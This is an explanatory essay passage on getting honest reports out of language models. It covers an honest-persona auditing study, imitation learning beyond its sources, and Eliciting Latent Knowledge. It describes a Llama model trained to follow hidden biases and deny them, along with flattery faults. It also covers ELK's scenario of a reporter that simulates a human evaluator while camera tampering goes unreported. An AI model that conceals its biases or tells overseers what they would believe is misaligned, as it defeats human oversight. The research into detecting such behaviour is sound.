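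To make the training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two system prompts, one neutral and one designed to encourage a fault such as flattery. The model being audited answered under both prompts, and Claude wrote a review after seeing both sets of answers. Comparing them gave Claude evidence about the cause of an answer that the answer alone would not provide. The filtered data contained 28,321 examples from several models, covering 11 kinds of fault.

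The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to follow invented biases and deny doing so. One bias was to mention countries' populations in brackets, even when they were irrelevant. Half of the test answers showed one of these biases. The table gives the percentage of answers that the reviewers classified correctly, separately for those with and without a bias.

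| Reviewer | Biased answers | Clean answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biased model without the adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Honest persona | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Honest persona reading unaltered activations | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |

Ordinary Llama is a more useful baseline than the biased model, which had learned to deny everything. Ordinary Llama could detect nearly half of the biased answers from the text alone. The honest persona did much better and often described the specific bias. None of the biases appeared in its own training data, so the information must have come from the biased model's earlier training. This is good evidence that a trained persona can report something the usual one conceals.

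The last row reports a stricter test of what the activations contained. In the best version, the adapter also processed the conversation before the review, which changed the activations. When Dietz and colleagues kept the original activations and used the adapter only for the review, average accuracy fell to 84.8%. A version trained on the biased model's own answers reached 87.3% under the same restriction.

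To estimate how much the honest persona relied on surface clues, Dietz and colleagues swapped the system prompts for biased and neutral answers. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma model trained on its own answers and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on answers from Qwen. The second model had not written the answers, so it could use only clues in the text. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the first model's knowledge of its own reasoning, but call the calculation approximate.

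On Qwen3-14B, the honest persona was also more accurate than linear probes on kinds of fault left out of training (90.6% against 81.0%). But its accuracy on fabricated statistics was very poor unless the training data included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that detecting an invented number requires the model to distinguish recall from invention, whereas flattery or a hidden goal may involve a choice that the model already represents. A more knowledgeable persona would also need to distinguish recall from invention, but the experiments did not test whether the honest persona answers factual questions more accurately.

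## Could a persona know more than the people who wrote the training text?

A model that learns by imitating people can know more than the best-informed of them, as chess shows. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on game records from lichess.org, a free chess site. Each model saw only games by players up to a certain rating, with the moves and results but no indication of which moves were good. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

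### Averaging out other people's errors

The improvement depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model gives an answer other than its most probable one. Sampling at temperature T usually means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, and a temperature near zero reduces the second to almost 0.

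At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator picks at random among its sources' answers, so its average score is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best source's score. At a temperature near zero, it always gives the most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote.

Suppose three experts answer many yes/no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the experts all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

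| Errors | Each expert | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 78.4% |
| Shared on half the questions, independent on the rest | 70% | 74.2% |
| Always shared | 70% | 70% |
| Independent, but most answers are wrong | 40% | 35.2% |

The last row resembles a set of popular misconceptions, on which averaging makes a model wrong more often.

In chess, the benefit came mainly from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, a temperature near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues think low temperatures remove blunders that individual players make at different moments. They also found that moves varied least among the players rated up to 1500, which may be why the model trained on their games gained nothing.

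Averaging can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Suppose a physicist, a chemist and a historian answer four-option questions, and each guesses at random outside their own field. On a physics question, the physicist gives the right option a probability of 1, and the other two give it 1/4. The average is 1/2 for the right option and 1/6 for each wrong one. On a test split evenly among the three fields, the imitator gets every question right at a temperature near zero, while each specialist alone gets only half right.

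But if the chemist and the historian share a misconception about physics, the wrong option gets 2/3 and the right one 1/3. To choose the right one, the imitator then has to infer that a physicist is writing, so a knowledgeable persona is most useful where everyone else makes the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. A majority vote can only choose among answers that people already give.

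### Results that no one had written down

Besides training models to imitate text, developers now give them problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This training favours any method that passes the check, including one that no person has used.

Models have also begun to produce new results. Scientific American reports that AI has been solving old mathematics problems for months, including an 80-year-old conjecture. Another example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of research had made it only slightly faster. Theorists hypothesized that no method could lower the exponent, and used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

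*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's Claude, running as an internal research model, discovered the algorithm in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input, although an employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and a model verified the main theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

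The algorithm modifies Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which uses an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The model may therefore have learned all the algorithm's parts from text, but the result was new. We cannot tell from the proof alone how much of the model's ability came from imitation and how much came from training on checked outcomes.

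This knowledge is hard to attribute to a persona. A character who shared the leading theorists' beliefs would have doubted that such an algorithm existed. The published account describes a task and a long session, and mentions no expert role. The model may also have had no stored answer before it began to work. In that case, nobody could have read the answer from its activations at the start, even with a direction that accurately tracked what the model knew. A character might still affect what a model attempts, since one who deferred to the consensus might never have looked for the algorithm.

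### A truthful superhuman speaker

Collin Burns, the first author of the work on contrast-consistent search, argued in December 2022 that a model could represent a speaker who knows more than any human. Suppose a model has information that no person has, and its prompt contains hard questions followed by the correct answers. If the model predicts well, it should predict that the next answer will be correct too, which requires representing truth as a property of the writer. A prompt might have the same effect by suggesting that its author could be a truthful superhuman speaker.

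Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how quickly the examples could raise the model's odds that the writer is superhuman. Suppose the best human can only guess at these yes/no questions, and the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. A superhuman writer would always answer correctly and a human would do so half the time, so each correct answer doubles the odds. After 10 correct answers the odds are about even, and after 20 they are more than 1,000 to 1.

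The calculation assumes that the model can recognise the correct answers and that it assigns some probability to a speaker who gives them. The researcher also needs correct answers for the prompt that the people who wrote the training text didn't know. These could come only from recent discoveries or from problems that a program can check. Twenty true answers made Alpaca more truthful, but people already knew all of them.

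Training on human text may also give a model little incentive to represent a superhuman speaker, because in most of that text the opinions of the most accurate authors predict the next sentence about as well as the truth does. Training on checked outcomes gives a stronger incentive, because it rewards the model for being right where those authors are wrong. But the model could learn to solve the training problems without learning to label other people's statements as true or false.

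### How many views look like the truth?

Even if a model represents the truth, a researcher still has to distinguish that representation from similar ones. Burns expected a model to have few "truth-like" features, meaning features that obey the same logical rules as truth. These might include what a human would say, what the model itself takes to be true, and what a misaligned AI would say. A researcher could find one such feature, search for another that does not correlate with it, and continue until they had found them all. Burns guessed that one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, would then identify the model's own view.

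Huben objected that a model skilled at role-play could represent hundreds of superhuman viewpoints, each with its own politics or religion. These would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also reject the short list. They expect a model to learn many features for the beliefs of different cultures, political groups and famous people, because such features help to predict internet text. They cite work by Roger, who built several different probes that were all accurate and all satisfied the rules of contrast-consistent search.

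Part of the dispute is about which features are active at once. Burns was describing features that a model represents whatever the question, and a model would seldom benefit from working out what Bill Gates thinks of a random sentence. Mallen and colleagues made a similar point about Jennifer Aniston. A model might therefore be able to represent hundreds of viewpoints but use only a few on any one question.

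In principle, a very large number of directions could be as consistent as the one that tracks truth. Suppose a model stores three unrelated facts on three separate axes. A true statement of the first fact is at (1, 0, 0) and its negation is at (−1, 0, 0), and the other two facts follow the same pattern. The direction (1, 1, 1) gives every true statement a positive score. The direction (1, −1, 1) gives the true statement of the second fact a negative score, but it is just as consistent because it still gives each statement and its negation opposite scores. Choosing 1 or −1 for each fact gives 2³ = 8 such directions for three facts and 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 facts. Real models probably represent related facts together, which would reduce the number.

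A researcher can search even a very long list of candidates by asking questions with known answers and eliminating every candidate that gets one wrong. If each question eliminates half of the remaining candidates, 10 questions are enough to narrow 1,024 candidates to one, and 100 are enough for 2¹⁰⁰. The harder requirement is that the candidates disagree on questions whose answers the researcher knows. No number of such questions can distinguish a speaker who is always right from one who is wrong only where people are wrong or ignorant.

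### What the model knows and what a human would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published in 2021, is mainly about that speaker. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses actions that lead to a video people like. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera to hide the theft. The video would look fine, but the AI would have to represent the tampering in some form to predict it.

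Christiano and colleagues consider training an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, would put what the model knows into human terms. Another, the human simulator, would predict what a person would believe after seeing the same actions and video. Both give the same answers in simple cases that people judge correctly, so human labels for those cases fit both equally well. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe.

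Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 examples, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 980.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of this concern in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, any model that always earns the highest possible reward will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator.

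The second theorem covers only training methods that do not favor any model over an equally capable one, so it does not show that this outcome is likely. Friedl and colleagues suggest using information from activations as feedback, which could make training favor some of these models over others. But a direction fitted to human labels is ambiguous in the same way.

A persona based on the best human experts is also a kind of human simulator. It could be much more accurate than the usual assistant on ordinary questions and still give the wrong answer about 3SUM.

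### Testing a direction without an answer key

Burns suggested comparing features' scores on questions so hard that people have no opinion. A feature for what a human would say should score close to 50% on these questions, while a feature for the model's own view should give a more definite score. The test requires that people really have no opinion, because they can be confidently wrong about a hacked camera or a famous conjecture. Even then, a definite score might represent the false beliefs of an imaginary superhuman speaker.

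The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another test, based on the vault example. It compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it still in place. People would see the same thing in both, so a human simulator must give the same answer in both. A reporter that gives different answers must be using other information, although it may be responding to some irrelevant difference between the worlds.

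These tests can rule out a simulated human, but showing that a direction is right requires knowing the answers. Mathematics is a good place to start, because a program can check a proof that no person could have found. Researchers could take a model whose training text ends before a group of problems was settled, record its scores for the competing claims, and compare them with the later proofs. Claims that most experts got wrong would be the most informative, because a direction that tracked expert opinion would get them wrong too.

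A low score on such a test could also mean that the model had not yet worked out the answer. Researchers should therefore read the activations before and after the model reasons about each claim. The output baseline should be the model's verdict after the same amount of reasoning.

Chess is a smaller version of this problem in which a strong chess program can evaluate every move. Zhang and colleagues' models learned from weak players. Researchers could look for a direction in these models that tracks the quality of a move, then test it on positions where most players at that level choose badly. If the direction agreed with the chess program there, it would be tracking more than the players' opinions. A similar direction might still not work for history or medicine, where a program often cannot check the answer.
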